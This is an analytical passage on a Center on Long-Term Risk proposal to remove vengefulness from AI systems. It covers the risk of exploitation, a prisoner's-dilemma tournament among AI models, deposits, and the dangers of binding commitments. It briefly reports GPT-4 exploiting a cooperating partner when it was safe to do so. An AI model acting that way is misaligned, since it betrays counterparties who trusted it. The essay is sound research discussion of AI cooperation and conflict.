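Vengefulness can protect people when others know about it, so removing it from an AI may lead others to exploit that AI. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledge this risk in their own proposal. If an AI that shares human values seems less spiteful than before, rival AIs with worse goals may offer it worse deals. Some models already exploit a partner when they can do so safely, as GPT-4 did when it had information that its partner would keep cooperating.

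They expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know enough about the AI's training to tell whether it is spiteful, or may have committed to a strategy before they could take its spite into account. They also think that reducing spite will matter most for AIs that have turned out badly anyway, and that making those AIs easier to exploit is less of a worry. On balance, they consider the proposal moderately more likely to do good than harm.

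The argument about ignorance holds only until rivals learn from experience. An AI that gave in every time would soon be known for it. But an AI without vengefulness can still retaliate whenever it would benefit from doing so, including by protecting its reputation. It is vulnerable mainly when retaliation would bring no later benefit, such as after its last deal with a supplier that nobody else deals with.

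An agent can also be easy to exploit because it punishes too briefly. Pal and colleagues found that Claude's strategy, which retaliates once and returns to cooperating after both players have defected, won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models. In their game, each player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. An opponent that always defects against Claude's strategy therefore alternates between 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is as much as it would earn by cooperating. If the game may end at any time, defecting earns slightly more, because the 5 comes first. Retaliating for two rounds instead of one lowers the opponent's average to about 2.3, so it does better to cooperate. An agent can punish for longer in this way without wanting the opponent to suffer.

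In a one-off deal, the AI needs some other way to make its threats credible, such as asking for a deposit. Suppose the supplier gains $1,000 by lying about its last delivery, and buyers catch half of such lies. If the supplier has left $2,500 with a third party and forfeits it when a buyer catches the lie, it loses $1,250 on average by lying, which is more than it gains. The deposit works even if the buyer isn't angry or no longer exists when the third party decides. The AI could also rely on a contract that penalises the buyer for failing to respond to a lie, or on a rule that the AI's operators have published and cannot easily change.

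These arrangements work only if the other side can check them. A deposit requires a third party that both sides trust and that can verify the offence, and a company could publish a strict rule but quietly ignore it. Where no such arrangement is available, an AI that others know to be vengeful would still have an advantage, and a developer who wants to remove vengefulness would have to accept some losses.

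Binding commitments are dangerous even without spite. Suppose two AIs must divide a resource worth 10, and each has bound itself to fight unless it receives 6. They will fight, although neither wants to hurt the other and both would have been better off with 5. A developer who replaces vengefulness with binding threats therefore has to limit the threats as well. A written commitment can exclude accidents in advance and specify the size of the penalty and when it ends, whereas a taste for revenge might respond to whatever cues training happened to teach.
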